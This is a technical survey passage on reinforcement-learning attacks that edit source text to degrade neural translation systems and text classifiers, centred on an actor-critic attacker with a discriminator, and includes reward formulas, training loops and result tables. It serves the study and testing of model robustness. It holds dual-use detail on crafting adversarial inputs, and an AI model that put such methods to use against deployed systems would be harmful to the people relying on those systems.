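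In Bahdanau and colleagues' method, the actor is the translation system itself. Each action adds a token to the translation, and the return is a version of BLEU. This return is split across the tokens, and the reward for each one is the score of the partial translation with that token minus the score without it. The critic predicts a return for every token that could come next. It is used only during training, so it can read the reference translation.

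On a small German-English collection, the method raised the score from 19.33 to 21.66 BLEU when the system took the most probable token at each step. On a much larger English-French collection, combining the method with ordinary training raised the score from 29.33 to 30.85, but the gain shrank to 0.4 points when the system compared several possible translations. The critic sometimes gave very high values to tokens that the actor hardly ever produced, and the method worked only after the researchers added a penalty for this.

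Zou and colleagues reversed the arrangement by keeping the translation system fixed as part of the environment and having an agent edit the source. A lower BLEU score earns the agent a higher reward. The agent can only replace or leave each token, so it doesn't have to estimate values for thousands of rarely tried actions.

### State and action

The state consists of a batch of source sentences and a position t. Each batch holds 50 sentences, split into tokens with the victim model's vocabulary and padded to the same length. The agent starts at the first token and moves right, deciding at each position whether to replace the token. The environment updates the text before the next decision.

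The actor and the critic share their input layers and an encoder but have separate layers after that. The actor also receives the current token with its neighbours on either side and outputs a probability for replacing that token. The critic outputs one number, the value of the state. When the agent replaces a token during training, it draws the new one at random from the candidate set, which contains tokens close to the original in the victim model's embedding space.

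The agent therefore learns where to make changes but not which replacement to use. If one candidate would ruin the translation and another would leave it intact, the actor can learn only the average effect of a replacement.

### The discriminator

Without a check, the agent could earn its reward by changing the meaning of the source sentence. Zou and colleagues therefore include a discriminator, a classifier that takes a source sentence and a reference translation and predicts whether they match. It has one recurrent encoder for each language, averages each encoder's output vectors, and passes both averages to a small network that outputs a probability.

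Wu, Xia and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Neural Machine Translation*, had used a related classifier to train a translation system. The classifier learned to tell human translations from machine translations, and the translator learned to make them harder to tell apart. In the attack, the discriminator examines the edited source text instead.

To train the discriminator, Zou and colleagues take a batch of sentence pairs, let the current agent edit the source in half of them, and label the edited pairs negative and the rest positive. The labels therefore record whether the agent edited the sentence, not whether its meaning changed. A pair in which the agent replaced a word with a perfect synonym is labeled negative, just like a pair in which it changed "hot" to "cold".

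The discriminator thus has to detect edits, and meaning affects its decision only indirectly. It can detect a replacement because it conflicts with the reference or because it makes the source clumsy. To catch "cold" in place of "hot" in an otherwise ordinary sentence, it must have learned which target words go with each. A small network that averages over the sentence could easily miss the substitution.

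### The rewards

If the discriminator accepts a sentence pair, the survival reward r_s is the probability it assigns to the source and reference matching. Otherwise, r_s is zero. At the last position, a second reward, r_d, measures the damage to the translation. It is the relative decrease in BLEU with no lower limit of zero, so it is negative when an edit improves the translation. If the original translation scored zero, r_d is also zero. The environment retokenizes the edited text before translating it, because a replacement may combine with the surrounding text to form different tokens.

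The full reward at step t is

$$r_t=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the discriminator has rejected every sentence}\\[2pt] \frac{1}{N}\sum a\,r_s & \text{if some survive and } t<n\\[2pt] \frac{1}{N}\sum\,(a\,r_s+b\,r_d) & \text{if some survive and } t=n\end{cases}$$

with a = 0.5 and b = 10. Once the discriminator rejects a sentence, that sentence earns nothing for the rest of the episode, and the environment disregards any later actions on it. It therefore forfeits the reward for damage as well.

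The penalty of −1 applies only when every sentence in the batch has failed. If 49 sentences have failed and the last gets an output of 0.8, the reward is small (0.5 × 0.8 / 50 = 0.008) but not negative. Zou and colleagues chose this lenient rule because agents that often receive negative rewards tend to settle for a reward of zero and stop exploring. Early in training, the discriminator can also be so much better than the actor that it would end most single-sentence episodes almost immediately.

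Averaging makes the rewards steadier, but a successful edit in one sentence also raises the shared reward for decisions made in the other 49, including bad ones. The agent therefore needs many batches to learn which decisions helped.

### A worked episode

Take a batch with a single sentence of four tokens. The discriminator's outputs after the four decisions are 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. The edits lower the BLEU score from 40 to 30, so r_d is 0.25 and the last step earns an extra 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. With a discount factor of 0.99, the returns follow from the last step backwards:

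| Token | Discriminator's output | Reward | Return from this token on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 + 0.99 × 3.59 ≈ 4.00 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40 + 0.99 × 3.22 ≈ 3.59 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40 + 0.99 × 2.85 ≈ 3.22 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.35 + 2.50 = 2.85 | 2.85 |

If the agent instead leaves the sentence unchanged and the discriminator's output stays at 0.9, each step gives a reward of 0.45 and the first return is 1.77. The attack's return is more than twice as large, even though its survival rewards are lower.

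### Long sentences

Zou and colleagues set a and b to give the two kinds of reward a similar size. This works for a sentence of about six tokens, but the survival reward comes at every step and the damage reward only once. The next table assumes that the discriminator's output is always 0.8 and that BLEU falls by a quarter. Its last column shows how much of the BLEU score an edit at the first token must remove to pay for itself, if that edit lowers the discriminator's output by 0.1 from then on:

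| Tokens | First return: survival part | First return: damage part | BLEU loss needed to repay the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.58 | 2.43 | 2% |
| 25 | 8.89 | 1.96 | 14% |
| 50 | 15.80 | 1.53 | 32% |
| 100 | 25.36 | 0.92 | 86% |

In a short sentence, almost any damage to the score justifies the edit. In a sentence of 50 tokens, a single replacement at the start would have to remove about a third of the score to be worthwhile, which is a lot for one token. At the last token, the same drop in the discriminator's output reduces the reward for only one step, so a 0.5% loss of score is enough to offset it at any sentence length.

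The rewards therefore favour caution in long sentences, and edits near the end over those near the beginning. Favouring later edits may weaken the attack, since Zeng and Xiong found that changes near the start of English sentences did more harm. But the table probably exaggerates the effect, because the discriminator averages over all tokens, so one edit should lower its output less in a long sentence than in a short one.

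### The losses

The critic learns to predict the return. Its loss at each step is half the squared error:

$$L^{v}_t=\tfrac12\bigl(r_t+\gamma R_{t+1}-V(s_t)\bigr)^2$$

The actor's term is the log-probability of the chosen action times its advantage:

$$L^{\pi}_t=A_t\,\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The advantage can be calculated backwards from the end of the episode, like the return:

$$A_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)+\gamma A_{t+1}$$

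For a finished episode this equals Rₜ − V(sₜ). A third term is the entropy of the policy, which measures how undecided the actor is:

$$H_t=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s_t)\log\pi(a\mid s_t)$$

It is largest when replacing and leaving are equally likely. Rewarding it keeps the actor from settling on one habit before it has tried the alternatives. Training minimises the combination

$$L=\sum_t\bigl(\alpha L^{v}_t-L^{\pi}_t-\beta H_t\bigr)$$

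with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05. The actor's term has a minus sign, so lowering L raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage.

In the worked episode, suppose the critic had predicted a return of 3.5 at the first token and the actor had given its chosen action a probability of 0.6. The advantage is 4.00 − 3.50 = 0.50. The critic's loss is 0.127, the actor's term is 0.50 × log 0.6 = −0.257, and the entropy is 0.673. This step adds 0.5 × 0.127 + 0.257 − 0.05 × 0.673 ≈ 0.29 to the total loss, and the update makes the chosen action more probable. If the critic had predicted 4.5, the update would have made the same action less probable for the same return.

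### The training loop

The agent and the discriminator take turns, each learning against the latest version of the other:

1. Train the discriminator on pairs that the current agent has edited and pairs that it hasn't. End its turn after 80 rounds, or earlier if its accuracy on new pairs passes 85%.
2. Record the discriminator's accuracy.
3. Train the agent for 120 rounds. In each round, start with a new batch, let the agent move through it from left to right, and collect the rewards. Then go backwards through the steps, compute returns and advantages, and update the agent.
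4. Go back to step 1, unless the discriminator's accuracy has stayed at or below 52% for 15 turns in a row.

If a round reaches its step limit before the episode ends, the critic's prediction replaces the missing part of the return. A working copy of the agent collects experience and computes the gradients, and a global copy receives the updates. The learning rate starts at 0.001. Training took about 30 hours on a single GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card.

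The stopping rule depends on the discriminator failing to tell edited sentences from originals. Half the pairs are edited, so guessing gives 50% accuracy, and 52% is barely better. A good attacker would produce this result, but so would an agent that edits almost nothing. The large weight on damage discourages the agent from editing so little.

Low accuracy also doesn't prove that the meaning survived, because a human reader may notice changes that this small network can't detect. Zou and colleagues note that a higher accuracy target in step 1 or a lower limit in step 4 would enforce meaning more strictly, but training would take longer.

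### Using the trained agent

When Zou and colleagues' agent attacks new text, it again goes through each sentence from left to right, but it now replaces a token only if the critic's value is positive, and it uses the token's nearest candidate instead of a random one. It no longer uses the discriminator or the victim model.

Choosing the nearest candidate is probably safest on average, but it means the agent now makes edits of a kind that it saw only some of the time in training. In the toy vocabulary above, "cold" has the candidates "hot" and "warm". During training, each replaces it half the time, so the actor learns about editing "cold" from an average over both words. In use, the replacement is always "hot", which is slightly closer even though it means the opposite of "cold".

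Zou and colleagues describe a non-positive value from the critic as the sign of an undesirable edit, but this is a weak test because the value describes the state, whichever action the agent takes next. Survival rewards are never negative, so the expected return will nearly always be positive unless the critic predicts that the whole batch will fail or that the translation will improve. In the example above, leaving the sentence alone also had a positive return, 1.77. To tell whether replacing a token is better than leaving it, a critic would need to predict a separate return for each action, as the one by Bahdanau and colleagues does.

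### How much access the attack needs

Zou and colleagues make two claims about their method that are each partly right: that it is model-agnostic, meaning it works on any translation system, and that it generates adversarial examples from source text alone.

The agent never uses the victim model's gradients. The reward depends on finished translations, so the same procedure works for a recurrent system and a Transformer, and could work for any system that returns text.

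But the attack uses the victim model's vocabulary to split sentences into tokens, and its embeddings to build the candidate sets. The agent and the discriminator also initialize their own embeddings from the victim's. Embeddings are model parameters, which the operator of an online translation service wouldn't normally publish. By the usual definitions, the attack is neither fully white-box nor fully black-box. An attacker could borrow embeddings from another system, as Sadrizadeh and colleagues later did for attacks on Google Translate, but Zou and colleagues tested only systems they had trained themselves.

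The finished agent can attack source text without reference translations, but training it requires parallel data because both the discriminator and the BLEU reward use references. Zou and colleagues trained the agent on the same data as the victim models: 1.3 million sentence pairs for Chinese-English, 2.2 million for English-French and 4.5 million for English-German. An outsider would rarely have the victim's training data, though other translated text might work.

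Training also requires many translations. A turn of 120 rounds with 50 sentences each can involve up to 6,000 edited sentences, and the 15 turns needed to satisfy the stopping rule can involve up to 90,000. Zhang and colleagues' search would use that many queries on about 63 sentences, based on the 1,423 per sentence that Sadrizadeh and colleagues measured. Training an attacker makes sense for someone who wants to produce adversarial examples in bulk, such as a developer testing their own system. For a handful of sentences, a direct search takes fewer queries.

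### Reinforcement-learning attacks on text classifiers

Most other attackers of this kind have targeted text classifiers, such as those that label film reviews positive or negative. Classifiers are more convenient targets than translators because they give the correct label a probability. The attacker can use the fall in that probability directly as its reward, without a reference translation.

Others had used reinforcement learning to attack text classifiers before Zou and colleagues' work. *DANCin SEQ2SEQ* (2017) used policy gradients to train a text generator against a black-box binary classifier. In *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019) trained a network that rewrites the whole text and can change words and single characters. They first taught it to paraphrase and misspell, using five million sentence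 pairs.

For the reinforcement learning that followed, Vijayaraghavan and Roy replaced the critic with a comparison between two versions. The network generates one by sampling and the other by always taking the most probable option. The second version's reward is the baseline for the first, so a sampled version becomes more probable only if it earns a higher reward than the second.

Later attackers also learned to choose the replacement. *Learning to Attack* (Zang, Hou and colleagues, 2020) gives every word in a sentence a probability of being replaced, and every possible substitute a probability of replacing it. At first, all words are equally likely to be replaced, and all substitutes for a word are equally likely to be chosen. The attack samsome replacements, applies them one by one, and measures how far the probability of the correct label falls. If the predicted label hasn't changed,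 the attack updates the probabilities with REINFORCE and tries again. This version has to learn the probabilities from scratch for each sentence.

When a victim model returns only the label, Zang and colleagues first train a general policy on their own classifier, then continue training from that policy. They mainly wanted to reduce the number of queries, since a recent attack had needed an average of more than 2,000 for each adversarial example.

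*RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these attackers, reverses Zou and colleagues' division of work by training a language model to propose replacements and choosing the positions by a fixed rule. During training, the model edits random positions. Its reward combines the fall in the classifier's confidence with the similarity between the old and new text, as measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder. In an attack, the method deletes each token in turn to find those that affect the classifier most, then tries the model's best suggestions at those positions until the label changes.

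Chen and colleagues tested the attack on natural language inference, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. The attack reduced accuracy to about 2% within 20 queries. In one case, the classifier predicted with 92% confidence that a statement followed, but changed its prediction after the attack replaced the final full stop with the letter g, turning "people." into "peopleg". Edits like this keep the meaning but are easy to spot, and a rule that restored the punctuation would undo them. The sentence encoder is also a weak safeguard, since Chiang and Lee found that it gives high similarity scores even to sentences with random replacements.

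*ReinforceBug* (Sabir, Babar and Gaire, 2021) has the algorithm most similar to the translation attack's. It trains an actor and a critic with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each new policy close to the previous one. The agent works on a whole collection of texts at once. Each action picks a word, one of 14 operations and a replacement. The operations include dropping a letter, inserting a synonym and writing "8" for "eight". The environment then applies the change to every text that contains the word and hasn't yet been turned into an adversarial example, which lets the agent learn weaknesses of the classifier that hold across texts.

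### Keeping the meaning

Zou and colleagues train their discriminator alongside the agent, so it can adapt to new kinds of attack. The attacks on classifiers mostly use fixed checks. For example, Sabir and colleagues limit spelling errors, grammatical errors and loss of similarity, and prevent the agent from changing items such as web addresses.

Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, trained a paraphrasing model with REINFORCE and gave it no reward if a rewrite failed any check. Three models check that the probability of the rewrite contradicting the original is below 0.2, that its cosine similarity to the original is at least 0.8, and that it is acceptable English. Training also penalizes the paraphrasing model for drifting far from its starting version. The baseline is the average reward of earlier rewrites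 of the same sentence, so success on a hard sentence counts for more.

A model trained against fixed checks can learn to get around them. This one learned to soften sentences by adding words such as "however" at the beginning or end, and Roth and colleagues had to add a rule to forbid this. Other errors still passed all the checks. For example, one original sentence reported that sales had fallen from 59.9 million euros, and a successful rewrite ended with the wrong figure, "from EUR 59."

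*Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (2024) uses PPO to train a paraphraser and makes mutual implication part of the reward, so the original sentence and its paraphrase should each imply the other. This is stricter than similarity, since "hot" and "cold" are similar but neither implies the other. It would be a sensible test of the source sentence in translation, though it would still depend on a learned model that can be wrong.

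### Reinforcement learning against translation in 2026

Translation systems are now so good that standard test sets no longer separate them well, so recent attacks are mostly used to produce harder tests. Zogaj and colleagues cite the actor-critic attack as a forerunner of their rewriter, although the two differ in almost every part. Their agent is a language model with eight billion parameters that rewrites the whole sentence, without a critic or references. The model writes several versions of each source sentence, and training makes those with above-average rewards more probable. This average serves as the baseline that a critic would otherwise have to predict.

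The reward adds up five parts, for difficulty, length, similarity to the original and two measures of grammar. If x is the original, x′ the rewrite and QE the estimated quality of the translation, the part for difficulty is

$$5\cdot\bigl(\text{QE}(x)-\text{QE}(x')\bigr)$$

with a limit of 2 in either direction. The similarity part is +0.5 if the cosine similarity reaches 0.70 and −0.5 otherwise, with a weight of 0.8. A rewrite that fails the similarity test therefore loses 0.8 compared with one that passes. An additional fall of 0.16 in estimated translation quality makes up for that. In the attack by Zou and colleagues, damage can't buy back a rejected sentence in this way, because the sentence earns nothing more.

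Zogaj and colleagues had first tried a reward that kept rising with similarity, but the model then made only tiny edits and its output collapsed into repetition sooner. Their looser rule allows real changes of meaning. In one example, a phrase about selling luxury to ordinary people became one about pretending to be one of them: the model rewrote "another valiant attempt to flog poshness to the little people" as "another swell shot at slumming it with the common folk".

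The method works well for producing difficult text. On test sentences from 2024, which the model hadn't seen in training, the average quality estimate fell from 0.74 to 0.54. Ten native German speakers also rated translations of 50 of the 2025 texts and their rewrites on a scale from 1 to 100. Average translation quality was 56.5 for the original texts and 41.3 for the rewrites, while the naturalness of the English fell only from 67.1 to 60.0. The least natural rewrites weren't reliably the worst translated, so clumsy English doesn't seem to explain the drop in translation quality.

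Such results are also possible without reinforcement learning. In *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts* (Zouhar, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a language model repeatedly revises a text while querying the translation system. The resulting texts were also difficult for other systems and languages. This method requires no training, but it must query the translation system repeatedly for each text, whereas a trained rewriter needs no queries.

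*Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues, 2026) returns to gradient search, using the gradients of Sentinel, the model that predicts difficulty from the source alone. The method replaces one token at a time, keeps about 50 promising versions after each step, and finishes with a second search that restores fluency. Across three translation systems and five languages, average translation quality, measured by xCOMET, fell from 0.93 to 0.82. Asking a language model for difficult text gave an average of 0.86.

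Zogaj and colleagues had no such success when they used Sentinel as the reward, possibly because Kalikman and colleagues don't require any similarity to the original, which leaves their search much freer. In one case, the search turned "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" into "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today."

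## What the trained attacker did to translation systems

Zou and colleagues tested their agent on seven translation systems that they had trained themselves. For each of Chinese-English, English-German and English-French, they attacked a Transformer and a recurrent RNN-search system, both with subword tokens. For Chinese-English they also attacked a Transformer with whole-word tokens. In each language pair, they had already used one of the test sets to monitor the victim model's training. This may have raised the scores on unaltered text a little, but it shouldn't favour one attack over another.

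Zou and colleagues compared the agent with random character noise and with gradient search. Both of these methods need the share of tokens to change set in advance, and they used 20% and 40% (30% for the whole-word system), whereas the agent sets the amount itself. Human raters then scored a random tenth of the altered sentences on how much of the original meaning each had kept, using the same 0 to 5 scale as Michel and colleagues.

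### Damage and human ratings

Each pair of numbers below gives the agent's result first and the result of gradient search at 20% second. chrBLEU measures how much of the source text the attack preserved, and the relative decrease is normalised by how much the source changed.

| Victim model | BLEU before | BLEU after | chrBLEU | Relative decrease | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-English, Transformer (words) | 41.16 | 33.72 / 33.46 | 0.804 / 0.749 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 3.73 / 3.23 |
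| Chinese-English, Transformer | 44.06 | 35.48 / 35.52 | 0.807 / 0.823 | 1.01 / 1.09 | 3.79 / 3.88 |
| Chinese-English, RNN-search | 40.90 | 31.58 / 32.94 | 0.785 / 0.823 | 1.06 / 1.10 | 3.81 / 3.79 |
| English-German, Transformer | 29.05 | 19.29 / 18.29 | 0.875 / 0.861 | 2.69 / 2.67 | 3.79 / 3.69 |
| English-German, RNN-search | 25.35 | 21.27 / 19.42 | 0.921 / 0.881 | 2.04 / 1.97 | 3.95 / 3.81 |
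| English-French, Transformer | 34.70 | 21.33 / 23.01 | 0.798 / 0.830 | 1.91 / 1.98 | 3.78 / 3.74 |
| English-French, RNN-search | 32.60 | 22.30 / 22.70 | 0.843 / 0.833 | 2.01 / 1.82 | 3.87 / 3.80 |

The agent reduced the BLEU score by 16% to 39%. Raters scored its sentences between 3.73 and 3.95, just below the rating for two sentences that mean essentially the same thing but one has some unnatural wording. Sentences with 20% random noise scored much lower, averaging about 1.4 for Chinese and 2.3 for English.

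Zou and colleagues stress that the agent's ratings stayed above 3.7 on every system with the same training settings, whereas gradient search needs tuning and can hardly balance damage against meaning. Their figures support only part of this. The search's setting does matter, since its ratings on the six subword systems fell to between 2.88 and 3.68 at 40%. But at 20% they were between 3.69 and 3.88 on all six, so one setting would have been enough for those systems. The search had serious difficulty only on the whole-word system.

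The search was slightly ahead of the agent on both relative decrease and human rating against the Chinese-English subword Transformer. Across all seven systems, the agent had the higher relative decrease on four and the higher rating on six. But the rating gaps are tiny. The agent's lead averages 0.05 points on the subword systems, and Zou and colleagues give no margin of error.

The relative decrease may be slightly unfair to the agent. Against the Chinese-English RNN-search system and the English-French Transformer, the agent did more damage than the search and its sentences got marginally better ratings. It lost on relative decrease only because it had changed more characters. Human raters are a better guide to meaning than a character count, so on these two systems the agent was probably at least as good. (One printed value is also a little off. The BLEU and chrBLEU figures for the agent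 on the whole-word system give 0.92, not 0.95.)

### Where to edit and what to write

In this experiment, gradient search and the agent differed in both how they chose positions to edit and how they chose replacement tokens. Gradient search sampled positions at random and used the gradient to pick the most harmful token from the candidate set. The agent had learned where to edit and always substituted the nearest candidate.

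The nearest candidate will usually be a milder substitution than the most harmful of up to twelve candidates, and this alone could explain the agent's slightly better ratings. It might also explain the large gap on the whole-word system, where every candidate is a complete word and the most harmful one is likely to differ in meaning from the original.

If milder replacements did about as much damage, the agent may have found better positions for them, or nearest candidates may do that much damage in any position. A baseline that put the nearest candidate at random positions would distinguish between these explanations, but Zou and colleagues didn't include one. Their random noise can't replace that baseline because it garbles characters instead of replacing words. Zeng and Xiong found that random positions can be hard to beat.

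### Speed and references

The agent's clearer advantage is speed. Zou and colleagues timed both attacks on the same 800 Chinese sentences, using 2.5 gigabytes of memory on one graphics card, and the agent was much faster. Gradient search has to run the whole translation system forwards and backwards for each sentence it alters, while the agent is a smaller network that only runs forwards. The memory limit probably widened the gap, since computing gradients takes a lot of memory and a higher limit would have let the search handle more sentences at once.

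The trained attacker alters sentences faster than the gradient search, but it first needs 30 hours of training. Sadrizadeh and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds per sentence for a similar search on different hardware. At that speed, the gradient search could alter 72,000 sentences in 30 hours, so it would finish a few thousand test sentences before the attacker was trained. But Zou and colleagues also wanted an altered copy of each of their 1.3 million Chinese training sentences, which would take the search more than three weeks.

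The agent also has the advantage of needing no reference translations once trained, but gradient search could do without them too. Zou and colleagues gave the search a reference from the test set for every sentence. An attacker without references could instead use the system's own translation of the original sentence, though the search would still need the victim model's gradients.

### Two Chinese sentences

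Zou and colleagues print two of the agent's successes. The first sentence is about 40 million French voters choosing the seventh president of the Fifth Republic from 16 candidates. The agent made these changes:

| Original | Changed | Effect on the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 第五 ("fifth") | 第5 | none |
| 第七 ("seventh") | 第7 | none |
| 名 (a measure word for people) | 位 (a politer one) | a slight change of tone |
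| 全国 ("the whole country") | 全国性 ("nationwide", as an adjective) | clumsy, but clear |

Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, and both measure words here are commonly used for people. The character 第 makes a number ordinal whether the number is written as a digit or a character, so a Chinese reader would easily understand the new sentence. The system had translated the original correctly, but it now had the voters electing "five presidents of France and seven presidents of the republic of France", which makes this a convincing adversarial example. The digits are the most likely cause, since both numbers turn up in the wrong place, but the agent made all the changes together and nobody tested them one by one.

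Zou and colleagues contrast this with the gradient search's version of the sentence, which changes a president to a foreign minister and 16 candidates to 6. They conclude that the agent is less likely to change such facts and tends to write a number in another form instead. But their search example comes from the 40% setting, where the search's average rating was 2.90. At 20%, the search's rating on this system was 3.88, higher than the agent's.

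The agent also had little to do with the choice of 5 instead of 6. The attack takes the nearest candidate, and 5 is presumably the closest token to 五 in the victim model's embedding space.

The second sentence reports that the authorities in Yemen are holding whoever committed a crime. The agent changed one character, turning 干案者 into 干案方. The suffix 者 means "one who", so the original word means "the one who committed the crime". Zou and colleagues describe 方 as a suffix with the same meaning, which is only roughly right, since 方 means a side or party, as in 警方 ("the police"), and 干案方 isn't an ordinary word. A reader would probably take it to mean the party behind the crime, which might be a group. Nobody would take it to mean the victim, but the system produced "the victim is currently detained by the yemeni authorities".

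So the edit roughly keeps the meaning, and the mistake is a bad one. Yet BLEU counts the new translation as an improvement. The test set has four references for this sentence, and a word sequence earns credit if it occurs in any of them. Counting the full stop as a word, the matches are:

| | "the persons involved in the case are currently detained …" | "the victim is currently detained …" |
|---|---|---|
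| Single words | 11 of 14 | 9 of 10 |
| Word pairs | 6 of 13 | 6 of 9 |
| Three-word sequences | 3 of 12 | 3 of 8 |
| Four-word sequences | 1 of 11 | 1 of 7 |
| BLEU | 30 | 42 |

The original translation is accurate but wordy. It is four words longer than the new one but has only two more matching words and no more matching sequences, so all its match rates are lower. The new translation has one wrong word. In training, this edit would have lowered the agent's reward for damage. The example is a good find, but the agent can't have been aiming for this kind of result, and the average fall in BLEU doesn't include the harm the edit did.

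### Which words the agent changed

To see which positions the agent had learned to attack, Zou and colleagues ran a part-of-speech tagger over the Chinese test sets and counted how often each attack changed each type of word. They ran every attack three times against the subword Transformer and kept the overall rate of change similar across attacks.

Random noise attacked all types of word about equally. The agent was much more likely to attack the names of people, places and organisations, other proper nouns, numbers, idioms, and suffixes such as 者. Gradient search also attacked some types more than others, but it missed some of those the agent targeted.

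Zou and colleagues think the agent's preferences show where the system is weak. This is plausible, because the agent was rewarded for damage and had no list of difficult words. It favored names and numbers, which engineers already consider hard to translate and sometimes handle separately before translation. Its preference for suffixes was less expected, and the Yemen sentence shows that they can cause real errors.

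Replacements of names and numbers are also the most likely to make the old reference wrong. The nearest neighbour of a country's name is often another country's name, and BLEU then falls even if the translation is perfect, as with Oregon and Quebec. An agent rewarded for lower BLEU would learn to attack country names even if the system translated them correctly. The discriminator should discourage this, but it may not detect every changed name.

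Some edits to names are fair tests. When the attack replaces a character in a Chinese name with a homophone, the English spelling usually stays the same, so the translation shouldn't change.

The counts can't distinguish these cases, because they show how often the agent changed each type of word, not how much damage each change did. An engineer could use them to decide where to look, but would have to read the translations to find out whether the system had made a mistake.

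The finding about idioms has some independent support. Zogaj and colleagues list the most frequent word pairs in the output of their English rewriter. "Low key", "real deal" and "dead set" each occur 27 or 28 times, and none is among the five most common pairs in the original text. An outdated reference can't explain this, because the reward compares each new sentence with its own translation. But the quality estimation model used for the reward might underrate good translations of idioms.

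### Attacking the other architecture

Zou and colleagues also tested whether an agent trained against a Transformer could damage an RNN-search system, and vice versa. Three of the six subword systems lost more BLEU to the agent trained against the other architecture than to the agent trained against their own.

They don't report how much of the source each agent changed in this test. It can be worked out, however, because a finished agent looks only at the source text. It should make the same edits whichever system then translates them, so the figures from the main experiment apply here as well. Source change in this table is 1 minus chrBLEU:

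| Language pair | Agent trained on | Source change | BLEU points lost by the Transformer | BLEU points lost by RNN-search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-English | Transformer | 0.193 | 8.58 | 8.76 |
| Chinese-English | RNN-search | 0.215 | 10.92 | 9.32 |
| English-German | Transformer | 0.125 | 9.76 | 8.17 |
| English-German | RNN-search | 0.079 | 4.85 | 4.08 |
| English-French | Transformer | 0.202 | 13.37 | 12.77 |
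| English-French | RNN-search | 0.157 | 12.35 | 10.30 |

In every language pair, the agent that changed more of the source did more damage to both systems. This explains the odd result that some systems were damaged more by an agent trained on a different design than by one trained on their own. From English to German, for example, the agent trained on the Transformer changed more of the source.

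Two of the French figures here differ from those printed by Zou and colleagues, who give a loss of 14.87 points for RNN-search under the Transformer's agent and 10.25 for the Transformer under RNN-search's agent. Those losses were calculated from the wrong architecture's original score, and using the right one gives 12.77 and 12.35. Alternatively, the subtractions may be right and the two scores after the attack swapped. In that case, the French agent that changed less would have hurt the Transformer more, which would break the pattern in the other two language pairs. The attack transfers under either reading.

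Each agent learned little that was specific to the system it was trained on, and what it did learn seems to apply equally to both architectures. The English-French agent trained on RNN-search removed 32% of that system's original score and 36% of the Transformer's. In five of the six cases, the agent removed a slightly larger share of the score from the architecture it had not attacked during training.

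The two systems may share the same weaknesses because both learned from the same sentence pairs, so they would have seen too few examples of the same rare words. Fadaee and Monz (2020), in *The Unreasonable Volatility of Neural Machine Translation Models*, found that trivial edits disrupt both recurrent systems and Transformers. An attacker's practice system can also differ from the real target in ways other than architecture. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, studied architecture along with tokenization, word embeddings and model capacity. Zou and colleagues kept the training data and the type of tokenization the same, which makes theirs a fairly easy test of transfer.

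Alternatively, the edits may have made some reference translations wrong, as may also be true of the neighbour replacements that transferred so well to Google Translate. Zou and colleagues had people rate the altered sentences but not the translations, so their results can't rule this out.

Zogaj and colleagues' results favour shared weaknesses, since their method doesn't use references. They trained one rewriter against the translation system NLLB and another against a system they call Helsinki. Estimated translation quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed as follows:

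| Sentences | NLLB | Helsinki |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| From the rewriter trained on NLLB | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| From the rewriter trained on Helsinki | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| From the rewriter trained on both | 0.51 | 0.46 |

Again, it made almost no difference which system the attacker was trained against. Both attackers learned from the same quality estimation model, so they may have learned to exploit the same flaw in it.

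Specific mistakes carry over from one system to another much less often than a general loss of quality does. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) attacks commercial translators by using imitation models, which are copies trained to reproduce a service's translations. One attack, which tried to change a particular word of the output into another chosen word, worked on the imitation models more than three-quarters of the time, but only 23% of the successful examples also worked on the commercial service Systran. Attacks built on an ordinary Transformer instead of a copy transferred to Google 8.8% of the time, about half as often as those built on the imitation model.

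Translation systems nevertheless share some weaknesses. Adding the German word "Siehe" ("see") seven times to the end of the input made Systran's translations almost unrelated to its earlier ones, with a BLEU score of 5.46 between the two. Adding seven random tokens instead gave a score of about 60. An outdated reference can't explain the difference, because both tests compare the new output with Systran's own earlier translations.

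### Edits that improve a translation

Zou and colleagues also reversed the reward, so that the agent received more when BLEU went up. They excluded edits that produce unknown tokens. They call a slightly altered sentence a "reinforced example" if the system translates it better than the original.

In one original sentence, Qian Qichen held talks with Tunisia's foreign minister. The system left out his name and wrote that Chinese and Tunisian ministers were holding talks. When the agent replaced the final full stop with a hyphen, the output became "qian qichen holds talks with Tunisian foreign minister". In another sentence, about buses parked overnight in a southern district, the agent replaced one word for parking (停泊) with another (停车). The new translation included the phrase "in southern district", which the first had left out.

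These are real improvements, because the added information is in the source. But the agent didn't raise the average score. Zou and colleagues say it helped "quite a portion" of the sentences, without giving a number, and the rest must have cancelled the gains. If small edits change translations more or less at random, some will improve by luck, and a researcher can pick those out afterwards. A translation also shouldn't gain or lose a minister's name because a hyphen replaced a full stop. The examples are therefore better evidence that the translation system is erratic than that an agent can learn to repair its input.

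Zou and colleagues suggest that such edits could become a defence, since they need no change to the translation system. For example, a program could translate several versions of a sentence and keep the best translation. It would have to choose without a reference translation, and BLEU would be a questionable measure of quality even with one, as the Yemen sentence shows.

### Later use of the attack

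Later researchers have mostly compared their attacks with other methods, as Sadrizadeh and colleagues did for their attack, TransFool. Zogaj and colleagues compared their rewriter with the original text and with the same model before training.

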